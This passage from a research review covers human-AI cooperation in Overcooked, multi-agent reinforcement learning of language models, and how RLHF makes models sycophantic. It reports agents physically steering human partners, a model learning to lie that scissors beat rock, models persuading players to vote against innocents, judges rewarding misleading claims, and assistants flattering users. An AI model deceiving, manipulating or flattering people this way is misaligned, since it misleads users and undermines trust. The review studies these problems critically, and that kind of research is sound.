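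The self-play and population agents did very well with partners of their own type and far worse with the second imitator. The team then recruited 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human imitator earned significantly more overall than either alternative. It earned more in three kitchens and about as much as the better alternative in the other two. In some cases, a person playing with this agent also did better than two people playing together.

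In the ring, the self-play agents would move in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited for the person to empty it, even while the person was filling the other. The performance gap between agents was smaller with real people than with the imitator, probably because people learned to work around an inflexible partner.

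These results don't show whether the better agent had learned about people or had just benefited from practising with a less predictable partner. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but couldn't rule it out. They suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to train in many kitchens.

### Many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, varied the partners instead. Their method, *fictitious co-play*, has three steps:

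1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with different random starting weights. Some may settle on going clockwise and others on going anticlockwise.
2. Save each agent before training, at half its final score and at the end, which gives 96 partners at three levels of skill.
3. Freeze these partners, and train a new agent with a randomly chosen one in each game.

The frozen partners never learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. In the corridor, if half the partners pass on the left and half on the right, an agent that always goes left averages 0.5, while one that watches the partner's first step and matches it can score 1. If nine in ten partners passed on the left, always going left would average 0.9, and the agent would gain little by watching. The method therefore depends on a pool of partners with a good mixture of habits.

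Partially trained partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups per game in simulation:

| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Increasing the number of separately trained agents from 4 to 32 raised the score with the human imitator from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it further to 128 raised the score only to 10.8.

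The team then recruited 114 people in the United States, who each played 20 one-minute games with various partners. Participants received $4 plus 10 cents for each soup. Their average bonus of $6.74 implies about 67 soups each, or 3.4 per game. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model that imitates people.

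After every two games, participants chose between their last two partners. They preferred fictitious co-play to each alternative, though the preference was only just statistically significant against the agent trained with the imitator (p = 0.047). They also preferred that agent to the population-trained one, although the two helped deliver about the same number of soups. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

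The experiment doesn't show that human data is useless, because a better imitator, trained on more of it, might have narrowed the gap. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained their imitator on half of that data. Carroll and colleagues had used about three times as much.

Every agent in the pool also has the same goal of earning as many points as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and cooks only with tomatoes. A fictitious co-play agent ignored this preference and helped produce mixed soups that were worth nothing. The paper recommends including partners with such preferences in the pool, even if they lower the score.

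A pool can also cover more conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in Coordination Ring with four kinds of agent. Only CoMeDi, the agent designed around diverse conventions, beat the average score of 3.25 that people get with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). Of 5,000 moments examined from CoMeDi's games with people, only 2,349 matched one particular convention with a probability above 50 per cent. Preparing for these players with a single human-like convention would therefore have been hard.

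### Many kitchens

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained an agent only with a copy of itself, but in a different environment each time.

Training on varied layouts was first tested in a simple game where two agents lose 1 point every step but earn 3 points for each step they stand on different green squares. On a fixed grid, agents trained by self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". If the starting positions and green squares keep changing, memorising a direction doesn't work, so the agents have to respond to the current layout.

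On the standard grid, an ideal pair would score 191 out of a possible 200, or 0.955, because it needs three steps to reach the squares. Agents trained on varied grids scored 0.931 there with unfamiliar partners, although they had never trained on the standard one.

Agents trained on varied grids can still develop private conventions. Two copies could agree that red always takes the northernmost square, which would work on every grid. A plausible explanation for the high score is that separate training runs tend to find the same simple rules. When the researchers added a second pair of squares that also earned points, the score fell to 0.404, which suggests that agreement is harder when there are more ways to succeed. This was still better than the 0.251 scored by agents trained with many partners.

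For Overcooked, the team wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and kept the five standard kitchens out of training. Agents trained by fictitious co-play in one kitchen scored zero in each of 100 new kitchens. So did agents trained with E3T, a strong method in which the training partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its partner's actions.

Eighty people then tested the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit, in games of 200 steps. The agent trained on many kitchens had not trained in either of these, but it scored significantly higher with people than the fictitious co-play agent, which had. E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchens, scored highest.

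Unlike the scores, the ratings favoured the agent trained on many kitchens, which people found the most adaptive and consistent, the least frustrating and the most enjoyable to work with. A version with extra practice in the test kitchen had a statistically significant lead over E3T in the overall ratings. The many-kitchens agent also had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues suggest that its tendency to give way may lower its score, especially when the person is following a poor plan. An agent that doesn't give way can score well because the person adapts to it, so a study that reports only scores may favour agents that people dislike.

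Extra practice in one kitchen made the agent worse in new ones. Combining varied kitchens with E3T's unpredictable partner had mixed results. In simulation, the combined agent scored 28 in the standard kitchens, while the agent trained on varied kitchens alone scored 131. In new kitchens, the combined agent scored 58, while the agent with extra practice scored 42. The researchers think the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

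### Working out a partner's habits

An agent can adapt during a game even if its weights no longer change. Most of the agents above use recurrent networks, whose memory lets a partner's earlier moves affect the agent's later ones. When Jha and colleagues removed this memory in the green-square game, the agents failed to earn a positive score. But a record of the partner's moves is not always enough. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested networks meant to adapt from the history in their input, and in a newer version of Overcooked these networks failed to infer what their partners were doing. The researchers suggest giving such networks a separate model of the partner.

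Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent the partner as a short computer program. Their starting point is that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. An observer can predict it without knowing where the person is going or why. The method, called ROTE, works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a record of what a player saw and did, and writes many short Python programs that could explain it.
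2. Each program predicts an action at every step. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other actions, since people don't follow scripts perfectly.
3. ROTE uses Bayes' rule to find the programs that best fit the whole record.
4. It runs the most likely programs from the current situation and combines their predictions, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

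Suppose there are six actions and ε is 0.1. A program gives its predicted action a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. If two programs are equally likely and the player's next move fits only the first, the first becomes 45 times as likely as the second, and its probability rises to about 98 per cent. A later move that fits only the second would make them equally likely again, so the estimate can adjust when the player's habits change.

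Ten people acted out ten routines in a grid world, such as patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the players' moves about as accurately as these observers did, and significantly better than the other algorithms. It beat people on some repetitive patterns, but people were much better at predicting patrols and tasks with a goal. The assigned routines presumably suited ROTE, which looks for scripts. The players also acted alone, so the study did not test whether using ROTE would make an agent a better partner.

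Writing the programs takes time, but running them is fast, so ROTE is efficient when an agent needs to predict many steps ahead. The programs can also predict what the same player will do in a new environment. In a simulated home, ROTE was significantly better than the alternatives at predicting which tool a robot assistant would use next. Language models controlled the assistant, so the result doesn't show that ROTE can predict people at home.

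### Steering a partner

An agent that can predict how a person will respond can also try to change what the person does. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to do this in Overcooked using only recorded games between people.

In one task, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it. The trained agent put a plate on the counter near the person and went to fetch ingredients. In one game, the person then dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the training recordings had used this tactic, but some players had put plates on counters, and others had picked up plates that happened to be nearby. Q-learning can combine these behaviors because a delivery raises the estimated value of having a plate within the partner's reach, which in turn raises the estimated value of putting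 one there. The researchers used a conservative form of Q-learning that lowers the estimates for actions missing from the recordings.

A second agent also estimated the partner's current strategy, z, from the last few steps, h. Its two extra networks train together to maximise

E[log d(s′ | s, a, z)] − KL[f(z | h) ‖ p₀(z)]

The network f estimates the strategy, and d uses that estimate to predict the next state, s′. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second discourages sudden changes in the estimate, because p₀ is the estimate from the previous step. The agent's policy then takes z as an input.

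In this task, soups made only from tomatoes earned double. The agent blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

Ten people played with the agents, completing 30 games per method in each kitchen. The first agent scored higher than agents trained to imitate human play or trained with fictitious co-play. The second scored higher than versions of itself that did not estimate the partner's strategy. That advantage disappeared when the partner was a program that always picked up onions, which is good evidence that the agent had done better by influencing people. Hong and colleagues also found that teams earned more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because any team earns less at the start, while the pots are still empty.

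Whether the blocking helps depends on what the partner wants. Blocking the onions prevents a mistake if the tomato bonus goes to both players and the partner doesn't know about it, but it wastes the partner's time if only the agent benefits. The agent would learn to block in either case, because its reward counts soups and has no term for what the partner wants, so a higher score can't show whether the blocking helps.

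How an agent steers a person also matters, because a person can ignore a plate left on the counter but not an agent standing in the way. Blocking may be one of the few ways to communicate in a game without speech, but an agent that could talk could explain that tomatoes are worth double and let the person decide. It would be reasonable to count steering as help only if the person would still accept it after learning what the agent was doing and why.

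Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword". An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective can make people worse at what they care about. They give the example of recommender systems that lead people to waste time on social media. They suggest making agents properly uncertain, particularly about human values and preferences. An uncertain agent would have a reason to find out why someone wants onions before it blocks the path.

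### Other games and longer partnerships

Most of the evidence still comes from Overcooked. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same five kitchens. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played 60-second games, and agents generally scored lower with them than with other agents. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), a study of agents that steer their teams, also tests groups of two people and one agent, but with only 30 participants and sessions of about an hour.

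The participants are usually paid volunteers. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) paid 73 people $11 each for a median of 34 minutes. Someone who has agreed to finish a short session may tolerate a partner they would refuse to work with every day.

Short sessions may also favour agents over human partners. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies, while teams of a person and an agent stayed at about the same level. An agent that is a better partner than a human in the first few minutes could therefore fall behind later.

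Some newer studies use tasks other than the standard Overcooked ones, where the whole kitchen is visible. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), people make burritos with an agent when neither can see the whole kitchen, which makes the partner's intentions harder to infer.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) tested language models as partners in a game that relies on verbal descriptions. In its second experiment, 142 people played with another person, with GPT-5 under its default prompt, or with GPT-5 under a prompt to use analogies, keep its descriptions short, and shorten them as the game went on. Exchanges were shorter and more accurate with this prompt than with the default, and people rated the partner higher, though still below human partners on every question. Because the prompt told GPT-5 to shorten its descriptions,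 shorter descriptions don't show that it had formed a convention with its partner. The overlap between the two players' vocabulary, a more direct sign of a shared convention, did not increase significantly.

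## What do language models learn from interacting with one another?

Researchers also train language models by having them talk or play games with one another, which requires no human partner. In a typical set-up, two models play characters with private goals, such as a seller who wants a high price and a buyer who wants a low one. When the conversation ends, another model scores how far each character achieved its goal. A game with clear rules can be scored without this judge, because the rules determine who wins. Training then makes the utterances that led to good results more likely.

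### Which utterance earned the score?

A conversation has one result but many utterances, so the training program needs a rule for how much credit each one gets. Suppose one model plays Ana, who is selling a bicycle and privately wants at least £100, and another plays Ben, who first offers £80. Ana speaks four times, Ben agrees to pay £100, and the judge gives Ana 8 out of 10. The table shows three ways to reward her utterances, using invented scores.

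| What Ana does | Whole-conversation reward | Share of the final score | Change in a running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for £120 and mentions the new brakes | 8 | 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 | From 2 to 3: reward 0.56 |
| Asks why Ben needs a bicycle | 8 | 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 | Stays at 3: reward 0.50 |
| Accuses Ben of wasting her time | 8 | 0 × 8 = 0 | From 3 to 1: reward 0.17 |
| Offers it for £100, in time for his new job | 8 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | From 1 to 8: reward 0.89 |

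When a model receives a single reward for a whole negotiation, training reinforces an insult it made along the way as strongly as its final offer. These errors average out over enough conversations, but long conversations between models take a lot of compute to generate.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides the final score among the utterances. A language model such as GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives each utterance a share between 0 and 1, which the program multiplies by the score. Ana's question earns a large share because the full conversation shows that Ben's answer led to the winning offer.

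*Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a judge to score Ana's progress before and after each utterance. The program divides the change by the largest change possible in that direction and converts the result to a reward between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no change. Ana's question gets no credit this way, because it doesn't bring the deal closer until she uses the answer.

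### From single replies to whole conversations

Yu and colleagues trained their model in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment for social tasks such as persuasion and negotiation. They scored utterances on several qualities besides progress towards the goal, and found that maintaining the relationship and seeking information helped most. They trained a reward model to predict each utterance's combined score from the conversation up to that point, then trained the policy one reply at a time. The policy reached an average goal score of 8.31 out of 10 on the full set of tasks and 7.17 on a harder subset, which they report as significantly better than earlier methods.

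Before combining the qualities, the program rescales each one so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest 1. If it does this within a single conversation, as the formula seems to imply, the final score cancels out. Ana's shares would become 0.33, 0.67, 0 and 1 whether the judge had given her 8 or 2. The policy would learn which utterances were best in each conversation, but not which conversations went well.

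Practising single replies also means that the policy never sees how its reply affects the rest of the conversation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, train on whole conversations. After each utterance, a reward model writes a few yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, such as advancing the goal, attending to the relationship and staying in character. The score for each quality is the fraction of its criteria that the utterance meets. The weights favour rapport early on, the goal in the middle and a balanced close at the end. The reward for turn t is

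0.3 × (weighted score for the turn) + (final outcome, on the last turn only)

A second network estimates the future return at each point in the conversation. If Ana's question leads to a position from which sellers usually do well, the estimate rises and the question gets credit, even though the sale comes later.

The table shows how versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B performed on average with four partners. Judges scored the change in the relationship on a scale from −100 to 100.

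| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Goals achieved | Change in relationship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 31.1 |
| Imitating expert conversations | 47.4% | 29.2 |
| Reward for the final outcome only (ArCHer) | 41.6% | 29.4 |
| Sotopia-RL | 48.6% | 26.0 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 35.8 |

Sotopia-RL achieved more goals than the untrained model but did worse on relationships, even though its reward covers them. SocialRL improved both. Across four models and four sets of tasks, it raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points, but the gains were uneven. In one set of scenarios based on film and television scripts, Gemma-3-4B gained 21.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B only 1.2. The paper says SocialRL consistently beat Sotopia-RL on these scenarios, but with one partner Sotopia-RL achieved more goals, 63.5 per cent against 61.0.

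Much of the benefit seems to come from the network that estimates future returns. When Wang and colleagues kept SocialRL's rewards but replaced this network with a comparison of each conversation to the average of a sampled group, goal achievement with GPT-5.5 as the partner was 9.9 points lower. That drop would cancel nearly all of the gain over the untrained model.

### Can a murder mystery teach mathematics?

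In *MARO*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models on murder mystery games. Each model plays a character, questions the others and gathers clues, and then everyone votes on who the murderer is. The other characters, called villagers, win if the vote identifies the murderer. Otherwise the murderer wins.

The paper describes its reward as breaking the final result down into steps, but the program simply copies the win or loss to every action. In a winning game, Ana's insult would count as a success. The more distinctive part of the method is how it balances the data. It uses equal numbers of winners and losers, so that roles which win easily don't dominate training. It then aims to make the winners' actions more likely than under the original model and the losers' less likely. (The loss function as printed would do the reverse, presumably because of a sign error.)

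Cai and colleagues compared MARO with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, with a version trained to imitate winners, and with MAKTO, an earlier method that also learns from the vote. On simple scripts, a judge's rating of the villagers' interaction rose from 50.2 to 60.1 per cent. On complex scripts, it rose only from 53.5 to 57.5 per cent. The murderer's rating fell slightly on these scripts, and the villagers' score for investigating clues fell from 15.9 to 12.8.

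More surprisingly, models trained this way also improved at mathematics and following instructions, with scores typically rising by 2.5 to 3.3 percentage points. Complex scripts helped more than simple ones. The researchers argue that models practise general reasoning when they plan and draw inferences about other characters. But the comparison models had either no extra training or training on the same kind of game. Training a model in the same way on puzzles without other characters would show whether the social part matters. Until then, practice at writing out long chains of reasoning could explain the gains equally well.

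### What does a judge's score measure?

Model judges can agree well with people who read the same conversations. In an audit of 100 SocialRL conversations, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.93 for goals and 0.95 for relationships. These correlations show that the judge applied the scoring rules much as people would, but they don't show that the rules measured social skill.

One of SocialRL's examples shows the difference. A character called Ethan has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without offending him. When the untrained model played Ethan, Benjamin proposed a one-minute limit and Ethan agreed. The judge gave Ethan 0 because the solution had come from Benjamin. The trained model suggested a timer, agreed to the ninety seconds Benjamin proposed, and scored 1. The relationship score was the same both times. A person who wanted a faster game might well have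 been happy with either conversation.

A goal score can also reward dishonesty. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim may help a negotiator get a better deal, and a judge that scores only the deal would reward the claim. The scores are also noisy. Wang, Chong and colleagues found that their judge could give different scores to nearly identical conversations. Their program therefore samples several replies and uses the goal score only when it differs enough among those replies. Otherwise it rewards the reply that best follows the model's stated strategy.

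The murder mysteries allow a more direct check because they have a winner. When villagers trained with MARO played simple scripts against an untrained murderer, the judge rated their interaction at 60.5 per cent, about ten points above untrained villagers, and their clue score was six times as high. Yet they won by identifying the murderer in only 25.6 per cent of games, compared with 40.7 per cent for untrained villagers. On complex scripts, the win rate fell from 58.1 to 42.7 per cent after training.

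### When the other player's gain is a loss

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in two-player social dilemmas. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the familiar names removed, so that the models couldn't just recall the standard advice. Another, *Trust-and-Split*, requires conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values them at 1. The players each send a message, then say how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests.

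If the player with the winning hand gets all ten coins, the pair earns 100 points, or an average of 50 each over many rounds. If both players always ask for all ten, each gets five coins. The player with the winning hand then earns 50 points and the other earns 5, or an average of 27.5 each.

The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each model only for its own points. Every model family they tested became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models had been more cooperative before training. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then asked for all the coins.

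The proposed correction, *Advantage Alignment*, changes the number that training uses to reinforce an action. For player 1 in round t, the advantage A¹ₜ becomes

A¹ₜ + β γ A²ₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ

where A²ₜ is the other player's advantage and the sum covers player 1's advantages in all earlier rounds k. The constant β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose that leaving the coins to the other player has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 3 for the other. Take β as 0.5 and ignore the discount. If earlier rounds have gone well for player 1 and sum to 2, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training reinforces the generous action. If they sum to −2, the total is −4 and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous after good treatment and to retaliate after bad.

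In Trust-and-Split, agents trained with Advantage Alignment averaged 41.6 points when playing one another, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents playing one another. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 and their opponents 30.0. Agents trained to increase both players' total averaged 49.9 with one another but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. When the researchers trained a new selfish model against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new model learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most points.

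The method is still fragile. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down in all three of its runs with the same settings. The agents also somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated. Training requires the other player's advantage values, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

### Reading other players and moving their votes

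In social deduction games such as Werewolf and Avalon, some players have hidden roles and try to mislead the rest. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, first rewarded a model only for winning. The results were unreliable across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. A loss might be due to a bad guess, a clumsy speech or another player's mistake, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

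The Assassin in Avalon was an exception. If its side is losing, it can still win by identifying the player who is secretly Merlin, so its reward depends heavily on one skill. The model learned to say very little during the game and to concentrate on the final guess.

Rewards for particular skills worked more consistently. When the reward measured how well a model identified the players' hidden teams in Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 per cent. To teach influence, the researchers had the other players vote on a proposed team with and without the model's message. The reward depended on whether the final vote matched the model's aim and how many votes had moved towards it. This uses the same kind of counterfactual comparison as the influence reward, except that the designer also specifies the direction of influence. All five models tested improved, by 10.6 to 21.3 percentage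 points.

When a model is rewarded for changing other players' votes, the reward doesn't depend on whether it tells the truth. In one task, a model protected the werewolf in a game by persuading the other players to vote for someone innocent. One version, DeepSeek-7B, increased the votes for its chosen target by 28.7 points and its team's win rate by 48 points.

Influence can also hurt the player who uses it. In a test without training, Zhang and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to plan how it would influence others, and its win rate on the innocent side of Werewolf fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When the prompt also asked it to track who was probably a werewolf, the win rate rose to 34 per cent. The team then trained models on both skills in full games. In nine-player Werewolf, the innocent side's win rate rose from about 10 to at least 95 per cent, and it won 72 to 96 per cent of games against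 nine other models. Parts of the paper are incomplete, including a learning curve that the researchers call a placeholder for an unfinished run.

Safety training can also use opposed roles, as researchers did in 2025. One model writes requests designed to draw out harmful answers, and another tries to answer safely. A judge decides which model is rewarded, so the attacker keeps looking for new weaknesses and the defender keeps learning to resist them. A defender could win by refusing everything, so it also needs a reward for helping with harmless requests. It may also forget how to resist old attacks. Piche and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by making agents play against earlier versions of themselves. Without this practice, their agents became greedy in one of the three games.

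### How realistic are simulated people?

Developers often want these skills for conversations with people, but a language model playing a person may be much easier to deal with than a real person. In the SocialRL tests, Qwen2.5-7B without SocialRL's training achieved 33.5 per cent of its goals when its partner was a copy of itself and 44.6 per cent when its partner was the larger Qwen3.5-35B. Changing the partner made about as much difference as the training. The larger model may have understood requests better or conceded more easily, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

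An over-cooperative partner also teaches the wrong lessons. Piche and colleagues trained a model to play Trust-and-Split against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a more capable model running with little reasoning. The learner learned to claim falsely that scissors beat rock and ask for the coins. GPT-OSS-120B often agreed, though most people would notice the error. A sales agent trained on agreeable simulated customers could likewise learn to skip explanations that real customers need, and the problem would not show up in tests that used the same simulated customers.

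In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) note that models given poorly specified characters often write alike, though prompts based on personality traits can produce more stable differences. The researchers built characters from real online discussions, gave them memories and had a "coach" offer them tips. The resulting friendship network resembled those in real online communities, but this doesn't show that any one character replies as a real person would.

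Staying in character is easier to measure than realism. In the murder mysteries, a judge tries to reconstruct each character's script from what the character said and did, and MARO raised the score for this reconstruction by about five or six points on simple scripts. Yet real people forget things, contradict themselves and change their minds, so a perfectly consistent character may be less realistic. Zhang and colleagues found that skill, too, can improve without a clear improvement in realism. On a five-point scale, ratings of their trained players' strategy rose from 1.21 to 2.38, while ratings of how human their play seemed rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, a difference that was not statistically significant. The players still made repetitive accusations and abruptly changed whom they suspected. The paper attributes the ratings to invited people but also mentions an automatic evaluator, so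 a model may have given some of them.

A better test would have several systems talk to both real and simulated people. If the systems ranked in a different order with simulated people than with real ones, developers couldn't rely on the simulation to choose between them.

### Does cooperation require training with others?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that the usual way of building AI ignores how other agents respond to it. (Solipsism is the view that only one's own mind exists.) Developers train a model on fixed text, improve it against a frozen reward model and test it on fixed questions. The text, reward model and questions don't change in response to what the model does, but people, companies and other AI systems react to it once it is in use.

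Trivedi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which competing booking assistants make false restaurant reservations to keep options open for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, prices rise to meet demand that doesn't exist, and people can't get a table while tables stand empty. Every system does its job well, but the harder each one exploits past patterns, the sooner others change their behaviour and make those patterns useless. The researchers therefore define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good arrangements rather than bad ones, and conclude that greater ability at fixed tasks is unlikely to produce it. They recommend testing systems with partners that adapt, designing institutions along with the systems, and preserving people's ability to make their own choices. They expect current methods to keep working in narrow domains.

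The best reply is that training with others may make matters worse. Piche and colleagues' models started out cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, presumably because they had learned from human writing and people's preferences, but they lost that cooperation when they trained with other learners. A capable model could also learn from history and economics how people respond to new technology, without practising on them. And an institution could solve the restaurant problem without changing how anyone trains a model, for example by charging a deposit for each booking.

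Trivedi and colleagues could answer that ordinary reinforcement learning is solipsistic even with two players, because each update treats the other player as part of a fixed environment. Piche and colleagues' results support this. When they removed only the term for the other player's advantage, the agents became greedy in every run. A cooperative disposition isn't enough either, since GPT-OSS-120B had one and a selfish learner soon learned to exploit it. The evidence so far therefore favours training that accounts for what others gain and how they respond, but it comes from two-player games with known payoffs, conditions that are rare in markets and workplaces.

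## Why does training on approval make a model flatter people?

A model trained on approval can learn *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests, even if no designer wants it to. A person who asks for advice may reward an answer that is pleasant to read but bad for them. Unlike a partner in a two-player game, they have no score that shows when the model has treated them badly.

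### When flattery scores higher

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is quality plus w times approval, the two answers earn

honest: 0.8 + 0.5w  flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

They tie at w = 0.5, so flattery wins once approval weighs more than half as much as quality.

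Which answer earns more reward depends only on the ratio of the two weights. With the weight of approval, w, at 0.4, the honest answer earns 1.00 and the flattering one 0.96. If some other change to training then cuts the weight of quality from 1 to 0.6, the flattering answer earns more, 0.72 to 0.68, even though the weight of approval hasn't changed.

Approval can influence a reward without being a separate term in it. When a judge compares two answers, their single choice reflects both how good each answer is and how much they like it, so a reward model trained on such choices learns the two mixed together.

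### How optimisation widens a small bias

With w at 0.6, the flattering answer leads by only 1.14 to 1.10. But because the ideal policy in RLHF weights each answer by exp(r/β), a weaker KL penalty turns the same small lead into a large difference in behaviour. If the reference model flatters 20 per cent of the time, the trained policy does so this often:

| Weight of the KL penalty, β | Flattering answers |
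|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 65% |
| 0.01 | 93% |

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the probability that the reference model agrees with it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers. Training changes the probability of agreement by

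p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀]

The sign depends only on whether m₁ is larger than m₀. When the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training has little agreement to amplify.

Because m₁ and m₀ are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can dominate them. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0.5 and the other 10%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.65. With β at 1, m₁ is 2.2 and m₀ is 2.7, so training reduces agreement. With β at 0.5, m₁ is 7.9 and m₀ is 7.4, so training increases it. A developer who checked a lightly trained model would see sycophancy falling and might not expect it to rise later.

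Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the people who compare answers. These people may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers therefore conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button, but they did not test this.

One study tested how often reward models favour agreement. Each prompt combined a factual question with a user's wrong belief, and a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. A model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and the study kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement,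 and less sycophantic on the rest. The reward therefore favoured the truth on most prompts, and the harm came from a large minority.

### What human preference data favoured

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had earlier looked for the bias in the data used to train real assistants. It began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user challenged its answer. Accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

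The researchers then had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful, empathetic or in line with the user's views. They fitted a statistical model to predict from these labels which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

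Optimising against the preference model behind Claude 2 (Anthropic's term for a reward model) had mixed effects:

- During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly tailored its feedback to the user's tastes, and increasingly repeated users' mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. The researchers report no such rise in agreement with wrong answers that a user suggested.
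- When they instead picked the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, both agreement with wrong answers and repetition of mistakes fell.

The same preference model thus increased one kind of sycophancy under one method and reduced it under another. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. A preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but this one did not. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the preference model's input, it selected less sycophantic answers.

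In a further test with 266 common misconceptions, the preference model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the model's preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation and the sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The sycophantic answer usually scored below a correction that explained the error, but it still scored higher 45 per cent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were not the users who held the false beliefs.

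### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second OpenAI account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the details.

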